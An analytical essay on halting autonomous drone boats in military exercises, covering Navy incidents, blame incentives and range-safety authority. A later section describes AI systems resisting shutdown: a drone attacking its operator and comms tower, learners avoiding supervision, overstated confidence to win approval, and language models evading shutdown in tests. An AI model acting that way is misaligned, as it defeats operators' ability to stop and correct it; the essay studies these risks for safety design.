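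Some of the pressure comes from people with good reasons to want autonomous systems soon. In March 2025, GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the Navy had not dealt with key obstacles to developing them quickly, despite critical needs. At an April 2026 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee, one speaker praised drone boats for reducing the risk to American sailors and criticized the Navy's "lagging approach".

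There is a reasonable case for letting a troubled run continue, because tests exist to find faults and a cancelled run finds none. If a fault shows up in one run out of 20, a programme that completes 30 runs has a 79% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.95^30). If cautious staff cancel ten of those runs, the chance drops to 64%, and a crew in combat may be the first to encounter the fault. A developer whose machines never fail in testing is probably testing them too gently. A US Army spokesman told Reuters in November 2025 that when units experiment with new technology, "hard landings, system failures, and weather-related impacts can occur."

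Stopping can also be the more dangerous choice, because other vessels can run into a halted boat. Reuters reported that one drone boat stalled during a Navy test off California in July 2025. While officials tried to fix the software, another hit the stalled boat's side and vaulted over its deck. So an operator who wants two more minutes to bring a faulty boat home under its own power may be right.

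Most arguments from urgency apply to the whole programme, but people on the range are disagreeing about a single run. If the Navy needs drone boats soon, it has a reason to pay for more range time and spare boats, but that need doesn't strengthen the case for continuing a run with a fishing boat ahead. Stopping rarely loses much, because the crew can usually repeat the run, and a boat that has already ignored one command is no longer producing the data that the test plan called for. The fisherman gets nothing from the test and never agreed to the risk. The case for continuing is strong if halting would itself endanger people, or if only the machine is at risk and its owner is willing to lose it, but it is weak otherwise.

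### The drone boats that idled in May 2025

Many of these interests were involved in a dispute over a US Navy exercise, which became public through The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). In May 2025, the Navy was launching about 30 drone boats that relied on Anduril's Lattice software off California. According to a passage of the article reproduced in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which left them "dead" in the water and a potential hazard to the other vessels taking part. *WSJ*, Keegan's summary for the news site Sherwood, reports that more than a dozen shut down. Military personnel worked through the night to clear them and were still towing boats to shore at nine the next morning.

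The software stopped these boats, so nobody had to decide whether to halt them. The recorded disagreement came afterwards, first inside the Navy and then in public. The press accounts don't describe anyone on the water calling for a halt and being refused.

In a routine Navy follow-up report, four sailors warned of "continuous operational security violations, safety violations, and contracting performer misguidances", and named Anduril. They wrote that there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and vetted the software configuration. The Journal noted that such comments were unusual in this kind of report. The Navy's position was that the exercise had been handled safely.

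The Navy and its sailors may both be right. The Navy was describing how one night turned out, and the sailors were warning about what might happen with the same configuration next time. If more than a dozen boats drift among other ships without a collision, the recovery crews probably did their job well, but that is poor evidence that the next dozen will also avoid one.

"Misguidances" seems to mean that company representatives had steered the military wrong. The follow-up report is not public, so it is unclear what they advised. If the sailors relied on the company's assurance that the configuration was sound, they may have had the authority to object before the launch but not known enough to use it. The word "continuous" also suggests that some violations came before the idling. If so, somebody had grounds to halt the activity earlier, and it would be useful to know whether anyone tried.

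The public argument began when the Journal published its article on 27 November. Anduril replied in a blog post that it does fail "a lot", as a company that tests constantly should. According to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, the company also called the reported failures a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests, complained that the stories lacked context, and suggested that its competitors had supplied them. In *Anduril CEO*, Albergotti (2025) quotes the chief executive, Brian Schimpf, as saying he expected established contractors to "fight dirty". Albergotti partly sided with the company, writing that "it's doing very well" if the worst charge against it is that its products sometimes fail in testing.

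The sharpest criticism came from four sailors writing in the Navy's own report, so the competitors' motives matter less than the company implied. A "tiny fraction" is also hard to assess without knowing how many of the thousands of tests involved a dozen boats operating among crewed vessels.

Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, made a better argument, according to a second-hand account in TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025). He cited an autonomous boat that correctly stopped after receiving a faulty command. A boat should halt rather than guess when it gets a command it can't interpret, and critics who treat every automatic halt as a failure give designers a reason to remove the halts. But a halt that is correct for one boat can be dangerous when more than a dozen boats do it together in the path of other ships. The argument also doesn't explain how a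 faulty command got so far without anyone catching it. A sound fail-safe doesn't excuse a bad configuration, which is what the sailors complained about.

Fourteen months later, at RIMPAC 2026, the Navy used drone boats running Lattice against the *Peleliu*, according to Sandboxx. Supporters of the programme can fairly take this as a sign that continuing was worthwhile. It doesn't show that the sailors were wrong, because they had asked for someone to correct and vet the configuration, and that request may have contributed to the later success.

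### Why people with the authority stay silent

Some objections never reach a report, because the person who could have stopped the run said nothing.

Rank is the most obvious reason people with doubts don't call a halt. A junior officer who thinks a run has gone wrong often sees a senior one calmly watching the same display and concludes that he must have missed something. If he does raise a doubt, he may put it as a question, which a confident superior can answer without stopping the run. This happened in the deadliest accident in civil aviation, at Tenerife in 1977. A flight engineer asked his captain, one of the airline's most senior pilots, whether another airliner was clear of the runway. The captain said it was and continued the take-off, and 583 people died. A set call such as "knock it off" is useful partly because it tells people to stop instead of asking whether something is wrong.

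Unclear responsibility also keeps people quiet. In a mixed crew, the sailor is in the chain of command but defers to the contractor's engineer, who knows the software but is outside that chain. Each can reasonably believe the other would speak up if something were wrong.

Then there is the fear of blame for a false alarm. In the earlier example of a rare fault, only one uneasy moment in 26 involved real danger. An officer who stops the boat every time is therefore "wrong" 25 times for each time he is right. If he cares only about blame, he stops the boat when

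(1/26) × blame for an accident > (25/26) × blame for a needless stop

so an accident has to cost him more than 25 times as much as a false alarm. Now suppose five people share the blame for an accident, while the blame for a needless stop falls entirely on whoever called it. His own share of the accident is a fifth, so the total blame has to exceed 125 times the blame for a false alarm before he acts. Few people work this out on a range, and most would act to save a life whatever it did to their careers. Still, the sum explains how an organisation can value safety sincerely and end up with a silent crew. It also suggests two remedies, which are to make a needless stop cheaper for the person who calls it and to make it clearer who answers for not calling one.

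In the US Navy, "forceful backup" means that a subordinate who thinks a decision is wrong says so plainly, and keeps saying so until somebody deals with it. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter in combat, just after the ship's crew and the carrier's air wing had spent several hours defending the force against missiles and drones. Fabey, in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment*, quotes the Navy's statement that a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" contributed to the shootdown and to a near miss of a second aircraft. The Navy also blamed too little integrated training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier strike group, and a lack of cohesion across the group.

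The Gettysburg case shows that a navy can treat a failure to object as a cause of an accident, alongside the decision itself. It is not evidence about autonomous machines, because the Gettysburg was a crewed ship in combat. The finding is also limited because "lack of backup" covers sailors who had doubts but kept quiet as well as those who had no doubts because they had lost track of the aircraft. Only the first group needs encouragement to speak. The other two causes matter too, since people who have rarely trained together don't know whose doubts to take seriously. Sailors, contractors and allies who come together for a two-week exercise have that problem from the first day.

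### When people object and the work goes on

CHIRP's *Unmanned survey vessel (USV) capsizes*, from a confidential incident-reporting programme, describes a civilian case in which the marine team for an uncrewed survey boat raised concerns about worsening weather. Managers were under commercial pressure and extended the mission, which pushed the boat beyond its planned limits. It capsized on the way home, in a busy stretch of navigable water.

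CHIRP does not name the owner or give a date, which is the price of confidentiality, so outsiders can't check the account. Its diagnosis is still useful for exercises. The operations team understood the risk and the commercial team did not, although the commercial considerations decided the matter. CHIRP also asks whether the people in charge accepted more risk because nobody was aboard. It is an easy mistake to make with a drone boat, whose empty hull says nothing about the people in other boats nearby. (Nor can planners assume that someone else will clear up. According to CHIRP, a recent decision by the International Maritime Organization means that state-funded rescue services don't have to recover uncrewed vessels.)

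A navy can put much the same pressure on a crew to continue as customers put on a company, even without an explicit order. Before the 2016 RIMPAC exercise, the crewed combat ship USS Freedom had dozens of pieces of equipment under repair, and its sailors had not passed an exam on operating some of its most important systems. Senior officers visited repeatedly, and Navy documents obtained by ProPublica show that the crew understood theirs to be a "no fail mission" with "'no appetite' to remain in port". The captain consulted his officers, and the ship sailed.

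### The fleet that came back to life

People can also disagree about what an exercise is for. The best-known case, Millennium Challenge 2002, involved no autonomy. The three-week American exercise combined computer simulation with live forces and cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the mock enemy. Early on, he launched a surprise attack that sank 16 American ships in the simulation. The exercise's directors refloated the fleet and then restricted what his forces could do. Van Riper stepped aside in protest and complained that the result was now scripted.

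The directors had a good reason to refloat the ships, because more than 13,000 people had gathered to train and the exercise would otherwise have ended almost as soon as it began. That reason doesn't justify the restrictions. Once the enemy could no longer surprise anyone, the exercise could still train staff officers, but it was a poor test of whether the American plan worked. The organisers later conceded much of Van Riper's point in their final report.

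The same thing can happen on a small scale when a machine is being tested. If a drone boat fails to turn away and the director resets it for another try, the crew gets its practice. But somebody has to record the first run as a failure, or the programme office will receive a list of successes that leaves out the most informative run.

### May a subordinate stop, and may a commander overrule?

Perez argues that the ability to stop a machine is an institutional practice, and that the red button is only one part of it. He divides the practice into four questions: what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. He writes mainly about civilian AI, but the questions fit disputes on a military range quite well. The safety officer and the commander usually agree on the first two but disagree about whether a frozen position report is enough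 evidence, or whether a contractor's reassurance should count for more than a sailor's unease.

Perez had two language models independently classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. When the harm was physical, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system rather than the authority. The incidents were not military exercises, and the classification is only as reliable as the models, but the findings are a reason to fix the stop link before arguing over who may use it.

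Where military rules apply, they settle who has authority better than most civilian law does. A subordinate can sometimes stop a run against a commander's wishes, and may even have to. American military law makes it an offence to wilfully disobey a superior's lawful order, and courts presume that an order is lawful. But on an Army or Marine range, the service's own regulations make calling a cease-fire the range safety officer's duty, and a battalion commander can't cancel that duty. If he orders the safety officer to let the firing continue, the order's lawfulness is doubtful, and the safety officer may be neglecting his duty if he obeys.

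Someone who has not been appointed safety officer has less protection when he calls a stop, unless local rules let anyone do so, in which case even a private has the same protection as the safety officer. Without such a rule, a sailor can still report a danger, but he risks a charge if he cuts the engine of another crew's boat after an officer has told him not to, even if his judgment was good. What he may do depends on the instructions for that exercise, so these need to be issued and he needs to read them beforehand.

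A commander can't overrule the safety officer's cease-fire while the unsafe condition lasts, but he has more say over the restart. On an Army range, the officer in charge can conclude that the hazard has passed while the safety officer still has doubts. The officer in charge still needs clearance from range operations before firing resumes, so those doubts can be considered again.

People can also legitimately go ahead with a hazard that everybody acknowledges, if an official with enough authority accepts the risk. The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, grades each hazard by how severe and how likely the harm is, and requires a more senior official to accept a greater risk. A programme manager can accept a low or medium risk, but a serious risk goes to the executive who oversees a group of programmes, and a high risk goes to the service's top acquisition official. The standard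 covers hazards in the equipment, while commanders manage the risks of operating it under separate rules. A safety officer under pressure can still use the principle, because it is easier to tell a superior that he may be right but that neither of them can sign for the risk than to say no.

### Who answers for a wrongful stop

A needless stop can cause harm. Perez points out that even an escalator can injure its riders if someone halts it without cause, and cutting a boat's engine in front of a trawler is more dangerous.

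A person who stops the system may be less at risk of prosecution than he thinks. In the American forces, the most likely charge is dereliction of duty, which requires wilful misconduct, negligence or culpable inefficiency. A safety officer who stops a boat for what looks like a swimmer but turns out to be a seal has committed no offence. If he cuts the engine without checking what is behind the boat, someone could call that negligent, though having only a few seconds to act would count in his favour. A fisherman injured by the halted boat would normally claim against the government, not the officer.

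An informal penalty is more likely, such as a lukewarm evaluation for the officer or the commander appointing somebody more relaxed next time. A federal statute forbids reprisals against service members who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety to an inspector general, to Congress or to certain people in their chain of command. It is less clear whether the statute also protects someone for stopping a run, and few staff sergeants will want to rely on it.

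Contractors also have money at stake. Under a standard clause in federal contracts, a contracting officer can order a company to stop work for up to 90 days, and the company can then ask for a higher price or a later delivery date. A ten-minute cease-fire on a range isn't that kind of order, and who pays for a lost day of testing depends on the contract. Planners could settle this beforehand with a clause that bars both sides from making claims over a stop called in good faith. Engineers would then have one less reason to hesitate before calling a stop.

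The hardest imbalance to correct is that when someone should have stopped a run but didn't, and nothing went wrong, they aren't held accountable, because usually nobody finds out.

### Making objections count

The easiest remedy is a protected stop call. Before the launch, the exercise director announces that nobody will suffer for a stop made in good faith, with exceptions only for recklessness and malice. In the earlier calculation, this reduces the blame for a needless stop. If five people share the blame for an accident, halving the blame for a false alarm lowers the threshold from 125 times to about 63. Crews may doubt the promise because it often comes from the people who write the evaluations. They probably won't believe it until they have seen a director lose twenty minutes to a false alarm and thank the person responsible.

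A second remedy is to name one person whose decision is final, as CHIRP recommends for uncrewed vessels. Someone who knows that he alone will answer for an accident can't count on others to share the responsibility. Naming one person also keeps a safety officer, a commander and a contractor from each waiting for another to decide. But it can make everyone else less watchful, and the person named may be the one under the most pressure to finish. The final authority should therefore cover only whether to start, continue after an objection, or resume, while many people should still be able to order a stop.

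The supplier should not have the final say. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose that when armed forces use commercial AI models, the state should keep control of the rules for escalation, the logs and the final approval of any action, and should treat the models as replaceable parts. They also want authorised staff to be able to reject a model's output without disrupting the rest of the work. The paper is conceptual and concerns software that advises commanders, so it offers no evidence about boats. If its proposals were applied to the May 2025 exercise, Anduril's representatives could advise on the configuration, but a Navy officer with enough information to refuse would have to approve it.

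Recorded dissent suits slower decisions, such as whether to launch with a doubtful configuration or in worsening weather. Anyone who objects can have the objection written down, with the time and the reason, before the person with final authority decides. That person then signs next to it. This doesn't prevent a bad decision, but a commander who has to sign under "position report has frozen twice since noon" will probably ask about the position report first. The four sailors of May 2025 recorded their dissent in a report written after the boats had been towed home, when it could no longer affect the decision to launch.

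A log cannot help in the seconds before a collision, and people can use it to record an objection for their own protection and then carry on. To discourage this, the form could include a question about why anyone who objected on safety grounds did not call a stop. The answer "I was not sure I was allowed to" would embarrass the exercise director, but if it came on the first morning, there would still be time to make clear who may call a stop.

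## Whether a learning system would accept a stop

In May 2023 a US Air Force colonel told a story that made many readers doubt that a machine will halt when told to. People who argue about whether to stop a machine usually assume that it will.

### The drone that attacked its operator

At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that had to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. An operator gave the final yes or no for each site. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying sites, so it killed the operator, who sometimes said no. Its trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried his orders. The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test* quotes the Society's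 published summary of the talk at length.

The Air Force denied the story on 2 June. Its spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, called it "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation" and suggested that people had taken the colonel's comments out of context (Demarest, 2023, *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*). Hamilton told the Society's magazine that he "misspoke", according to Aviacionline. The Society's correction, copied in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*, adds that the thought experiment came from outside the military. It quotes Hamilton as saying "We've never run that experiment" and that they wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

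Hamilton's explanation is more convincing than Stefanek's, because the summary quoted Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation", and it is hard to think of a context that would make those words hypothetical. No public evidence shows that the simulation took place.

The story still circulates as fact. An undated page on the Belarusian news site CTV.by says that a drone's AI decided to eliminate its operator during a simulated test, and doesn't mention the denial. The page credits The Guardian, but Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023) records that The Guardian reported Hamilton's retraction on 3 June.

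### Points for destroying targets

The reasoning behind the story is sound, within limits. It assumes reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, collects points and adjusts itself to collect more. Suppose each destroyed site earns 10 points, the operator refuses three sites out of ten, and nothing else counts. The software earns 70 points if it obeys and 100 if it strikes all ten sites. Deducting 50 points for killing the operator reduces that route to 50, but destroying the tower carries no penalty and still leads to 100, because each new penalty covers only the trick that the trainers have already seen.

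*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a paper presenting simple test environments for learning software, describes the same problem using the example of a red button. If shutdown scores zero, the software gains by preventing it when continuing is expected to earn points, and by causing it when continuing is expected to lose them, perhaps because points are deducted for each minute of flight.

For Hamilton's story to work, the drone must be able to fire without approval, in addition to having a bad scoring rule. If its weapon stays locked until approval arrives, killing the operator ends the strikes and the points. The drone has an incentive to kill the operator only if it may fire unless told not to, as with a human on the loop, or if it continues its mission after losing its link. The simulation would also have to include an operator and a tower that the drone could destroy, and the software would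 have to attack them at least once in training before it could learn that doing so raised its score.

Trainers could award points only for approved strikes, so that the drone would need a living operator to score. But the drone could then score more by getting the operator to approve more strikes, for example by reporting more confidence in a target than the sensors justified. The War Zone asked why anyone would rely on deducting points for attacks on friendly forces when the designers could block such attacks entirely. For an exercise, a block is the better approach because it does not depend on getting the points right.

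### The off-switch game

Another approach is to design software that gains by letting a person stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed when this happens in *The Off-Switch Game*. In their model, a robot considering an action can act at once, bypassing the person, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is good for the person but is unsure whether the action is good.

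Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. A person who never makes a mistake would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the person errs with probability *e* in either case, waiting is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 20 × *e* = 9 − 11*e*

Waiting is therefore better than acting only if 9 − 11*e* is more than 7, so *e* must be below 2/11, or about 0.18.

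The limit depends heavily on how sure the software is that the action is good:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Waiting is better if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 46% of the time |
| 0.9 | 7.0 | 18% of the time |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 2% of the time |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 0.2% of the time |

Overconfident software would thus override nearly any human operator. Software that was certain an action was good would have no reason to wait for anyone who might be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. A range safety officer is a much better judge than a toddler, but software that wrongly assigned a 99.9% probability to its target being correct would override both. Setting the software's confidence below what the evidence warrants is also a problem,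 because it would then request confirmation for everything and be of little use.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for different human error rates when the action is good and when it is bad. In the example, waiting is worth 9 − 9*f* − 2*m*, where *f* is the chance that the person stops a good action and *m* the chance that the person allows a bad one. Needless stops reduce this value more because good actions are so common. An operator who never missed a danger but stopped a quarter of the good runs would be doing what most exercise directors want. But those stops would lower the value of waiting to 6.75, and the software would do better, by its own calculation, to go ahead without asking.

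### What the game assumes

The favourable result depends on the mathematical model's assumptions. The robot must be aiming at what is good for the person, which Hamilton's drone was not. The person must know how good the action really is and usually choose accordingly. The model also assumes a single decision and no penalty for waiting, but in an exercise the machine may be closing on a ship while it waits. If the delay carries a one-point penalty, the person in the example must err less than 9% of the time, instead of 18%, for the result to hold.

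The assumption about knowledge often fails on a range. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that when the machine has information the person lacks, its best choice is sometimes to avoid shutdown, even if the person reasons perfectly. For example, a drone boat might detect a swimmer and begin to swerve while the operator, whose display is three seconds behind, sees only an unexplained turn and orders a halt. The boat might be right to finish the swerve. But the operator can't tell that boat from one swerving because of a faulty sensor, so the case for letting machines make such exceptions is weak unless somebody has thoroughly tested the sensor.

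### When operators disagree

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of a second person for future work. With two operators, software designed this way has to estimate whose judgment is more reliable.

Suppose the safety officer says stop and the commander says continue. The action is still good with probability 0.9 before anyone speaks. The software estimates that the safety officer errs 5% of the time and the commander 20%, independently. If the action is good, this pattern of answers has a probability of 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. If it is bad, the probability is 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. The chance that the action is bad is now

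(0.1 × 0.19) / (0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.04) = about 35%

so acting is worth about −0.4 and the machine stops. If the software instead puts the safety officer's error rate at 10%, the chance that the action is bad is only 20%. Acting is then worth 4, and the machine carries on over the safety officer's objection. A small change in an estimate that nobody on the range can see has reversed the outcome.

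The estimate may also be unfair to cautious people. In the earlier example of a rare fault, an officer who stopped the boat whenever he felt uneasy was right once in 26 stops. Software that used only his stops would rate him as nearly always wrong. It would also have to count the 95% of safe runs he let continue in order to rate him as a good judge.

The commander and the safety officer can disagree without either being mistaken, if the commander puts more weight on the training and the safety officer on the risk. More data about their past accuracy won't settle that disagreement. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) is the closest formal treatment of the problem. It allows for one person who holds several sets of values at once, which can leave two options with no ranking between them, but it doesn't cover two people with different authority.

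Whether a system would accept a stop also depends on the value its designers assign to an accident. In the earlier example with three voting observers, where harm was set at −20, letting a majority decide is worth 8.7 and letting any one observer stop the run is worth 7.7. If harm is set at −2,000, which is closer to how people think about a death, the majority rule is worth −12 and the "any one" rule 6.1. Software with the milder figure would therefore favour the majority rule and disregard a lone objector.

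For these reasons, the software should obey a stop command in an exercise rather than weigh it as one more piece of evidence. A large penalty for disobedience isn't enough, because a large enough reward can still outweigh it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study the conditions under which blocking a shutdown is never the better choice. As Perez summarises the result, the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task, so designers have to rank the stop command above every other objective. The factory standard for emergency stops uses the same ranking. The software can still estimate whose advice to follow about a route or a search pattern, where a wrong guess does less harm.

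### Training that ignores interruptions

A system can also learn to avoid stops without representing the people who give them. Suppose a boat in training can reach a hulk directly, for 10 points, or by a detour behind an island, for 8. On the direct route, staff halt the boat in half the runs, and a halted run earns nothing. Staff can't see the boat behind the island, so they never halt it there. The direct route averages 5 points and the detour 8, so the software learns to take the detour. It has learned to stay where people can't supervise it, although no one intended this and nothing in its program refers to a stop button.

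In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy called safe interruptibility. The system is meant to learn the same behaviour it would have learned without interruptions, so that it neither avoids nor seeks them. Their method treats a stop as an action forced on the system from outside and prevents the stop from lowering the value the system assigns to its own choices.

Two standard learning methods show the difference. Both estimate how many points each action will eventually bring, and both update the estimate after every step:

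- Q-learning uses the reward just received plus the value of the *best* next action, whatever the boat does next.
- Sarsa uses the reward just received plus the value of the action the boat *actually* takes next.

At the place where staff halt the boat, "continue" is worth 10 and "halt" is worth 0. Q-learning values the direct route at 10 even though people often force a halt, so it keeps to that route. Sarsa averages the two values, gets 5, and takes the detour. *AI Safety Gridworlds* therefore lists Q-learning as safely interruptible and Sarsa as not, though a simple modification can sometimes make methods like Sarsa safely interruptible.

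The result depends on the system getting enough uninterrupted experience to learn what "continue" is worth, so staff can't halt every run from the start. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes interruptions that become more frequent as training goes on, and extends the idea to several machines that learn at the same time. Groups are harder because halting one boat changes what the others experience. A boat that follows others could learn to avoid the one people stop most often.

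Engineers can also undo the benefit by logging a halted run as a completed run that scored zero, because even Q-learning will then count the stop against the direct route. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes moving the software into a simulated world when somebody presses the button, so that it keeps collecting points while the real machine stands still. This removes the loss of points, but it seems a poor fit for an armed vehicle, whose software would need a reliable way back to the real world before anyone restarted it.

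In the off-switch game, the machine treats a stop as evidence that it was probably about to do something bad. A safely interruptible learner discards that evidence, so being stopped won't teach it that fishing boats matter. For exercises, discarding it is probably safer, since the engineers can study the stopped runs and change the software deliberately. They can also check whether stops affected what the system learned by training one copy with interruptions and one without, then comparing the routes.

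Neither idea guarantees a halt. Safe interruptibility concerns what a system learns, not whether the command arrives. Many machines also don't learn during an exercise, because their engineers lock the software beforehand. The training runs still matter in that case, because the boat would still go behind the island as it had learned to do in training.

### The claim that weapons may resist recall

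In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) apply this theory to weapons. They warn of a "stop button problem", in which a weapon resists shutdown because the command conflicts with its mission. In their scenario, commanders try to recall a unit as a crisis calms down, but it keeps fighting because its objective is to "defend at all costs". They conclude that the diplomats drafting rules in Geneva are wrong to assume that human control will always be available.

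The scenario is invented, and the work cited for the problem is a theoretical paper from 2015. There is no publicly documented case of a military machine receiving a valid stop command and resisting it because of something it had learned. Investigators traced the well-known failures to causes such as a software anomaly in the Fire Scout case and a badly configured control system in the Chancellorsville case. In combat, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty*, which relays a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian analysts found that AI had guided the drone and that it carried no radio. The drone could not have resisted a recall because it had no way to receive one.

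The lack of a case is only moderately reassuring. Few weapons in service are likely to use software trained the way the theory describes, armed forces don't publish every failure, and an investigator who found a drone taking odd detours might well record a navigation fault. Tests of language models in 2025 and 2026 found that some models sometimes evaded shutdown even when told to allow it. Perez takes this as proof that such behaviour is possible but not that it is common, and Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers it weak support for the gravest fears. Those models are very different from the software that steers a drone boat. Colijn and Podar are right that designers shouldn't assume obedience, but "may resist" describes a theoretical possibility, and their blunter statement that AI "resists shutdown" goes beyond the evidence.

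The strongest reply is that a stop path outside the learned software, such as a separate receiver and relay, works whether or not that software cooperates. Perez argues that an AI model only produces output, which has no effect until an ordinary program carries it out. He concludes that a stop must rely on controls that the system can't alter, disable or get around.

Preventing a vehicle from getting around a stop is difficult, because software that can't touch the relay can still steer behind an island where the stop signal doesn't reach. An automatic halt on losing the stop link, already useful against jamming, also stops a vehicle that goes out of range. People may rely on the learned software's reports of its own position and confidence when deciding whether to stop the vehicle. A fault in the software can then hide the danger, so the range safety officer needs at least one independent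 source, such as a radar track or an observer in a chase boat.

A machine can also obey too readily. Perez cites a civilian AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator's powers because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A prankster could leave a drone boat drifting in a shipping lane if it halted for anyone who sounded official, and a boat that also handed over control would be far more dangerous.

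Before an exercise, engineers can test the stop without predicting what the learned software will do. They replace the software with a simple program that always commands full speed and never responds to a stop, then send the boat across empty water with no explosives aboard. If the boat halts on command, and halts again when they cut the link, the stop does not depend on how the software responds.

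## Stand-downs and the decision to restart

An exercise director who has stopped a machine eventually has to decide whether it may run again. That decision takes a good deal of preparation, and doing the work in the wrong order can destroy evidence the director needs.

### From the halt to the restart

After an accident or a near miss, the people running the exercise have seven jobs:

1. Make the machine safe, and verify that it is before anyone approaches.
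2. Account for everyone who was nearby, including the crews of towing and chase boats.
3. Preserve the logs from the machine, the consoles and the radios.
4. Warn other units that use the same machine or software.
5. Find out what happened and why.
6. Correct the fault, which may lie in the equipment, the procedures or the training.
7. Authorise the restart.

Making the machine safe can conflict with preserving the logs. Cutting the power may erase whatever the boat's computer held in working memory, such as the last few commands it received. Leaving the power on is also risky, because many recorders write over their oldest data. If a recorder keeps two hours of data and the tow home takes three, it will overwrite everything from the accident. Crews can avoid both problems with a recorder that saves data permanently and has its own off switch. Staff should also note how far apart the consoles'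 clocks are, so that investigators can put the commands in the right order.

The warning to other units should go out before anyone knows the cause. A message such as "A boat under tow has started by itself, so keep people clear of tow lines" is enough to protect another crew that afternoon.

After a serious accident, the US armed forces usually keep the safety investigation separate from any inquiry into blame, and they can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements against them. Witnesses then speak more freely, but the public often learns little about the cause.

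### Who orders each kind of halt, and who lifts it

| Halt | Who usually orders it | Who usually lifts it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause of minutes | The range safety officer or a pilot, and often anyone present | The officer in charge with range clearance, or in the air a flight lead, mission commander or exercise director |
| End of one exercise | The exercise director | Nobody, because the next exercise needs its own approval |
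| Stand-down of a unit | Its commander or a superior | Whoever ordered it, or a superior |
| Grounding of a whole type | The authority that clears the type for use | The same authority |

American rules are most specific about pauses that last minutes, for which the Army, Marines and Air Force all name people who can approve a restart. Stand-downs depend more on a commander's judgment. The foreword to the U.S. Navy's safety manual, *OPNAV M-5100.23* (2022), requires the chain of command to reduce risk at the appropriate level and not let it "blindly cascade down". On that principle, a unit's commander could handle one crew's mistake, but a software fault would go to whoever is responsible for all the boats that run the software.

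A Navy safety stand-down usually lasts a day. Sailors stop all normal work except emergency repairs, correct known hazards and retrain. The term can also cover orders that let vessels keep operating. In January 2007 the Navy ordered a stand-down for all its submarines after two accidents, one of which killed two sailors. A spokesman told Stars and Stripes (2007) that the submarines would not stop sailing, because those on deployment could not simply halt in mid-ocean. An order to stand down drone boats should therefore specify whether crews may still move them, tow them or switch them on.

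One office, Naval Air Systems Command, can ground a type of Navy or Marine aircraft and clear it to fly again. It is less clear who would do this for a small drone boat. In the Californian tests of summer 2025, one Navy office bought boats, a Pentagon unit acquired technology for the tests, and a third organisation spoke for the tests after an accident. Each could halt part of the work, but a crew elsewhere with the same type of boat might not have heard about the halt from any of them.

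### The towing accident at Channel Islands Harbor

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor, California, when the drone accelerated past it and capsized it. The captain went into the water, was rescued and declined medical attention. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a spokesperson for Naval Information Warfare Systems Command (NAVWAR) said that the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The spokesperson said that all participants immediately held a safety stand-down and that the organisers were adding safety procedures. Unnamed sources said the Navy also ended the test early.

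NAVWAR did not tell DefenseScoop whether a person or a technical fault had produced the command. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributed it to a "human participant", which went further than the official statement.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, gives a much fuller account in her 2026 book *Project Maven*, in a passage that Isegoria reproduces. She is the only source for most of the following sequence:

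1. The drones left under tow with their engines in neutral and their autonomy off. Crews were not supposed to enable it until the boats were well out to sea.
2. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled one drone's safety lock, which was there to keep the autonomy off.
3. The autonomy came on. The software, made by the defence contractor L3Harris, had to keep the drone 80 metres from all other objects, and the drone sped away with the tow line still attached.
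4. The drone swerved from side to side ahead of the towboat and capsized it. The towboat's captain had no way to take control.
5. The drone turned back and headed quickly towards the capsized boat. Another towboat's captain put his vessel in between, and a third towboat pulled the man out, three minutes after the drone first moved.

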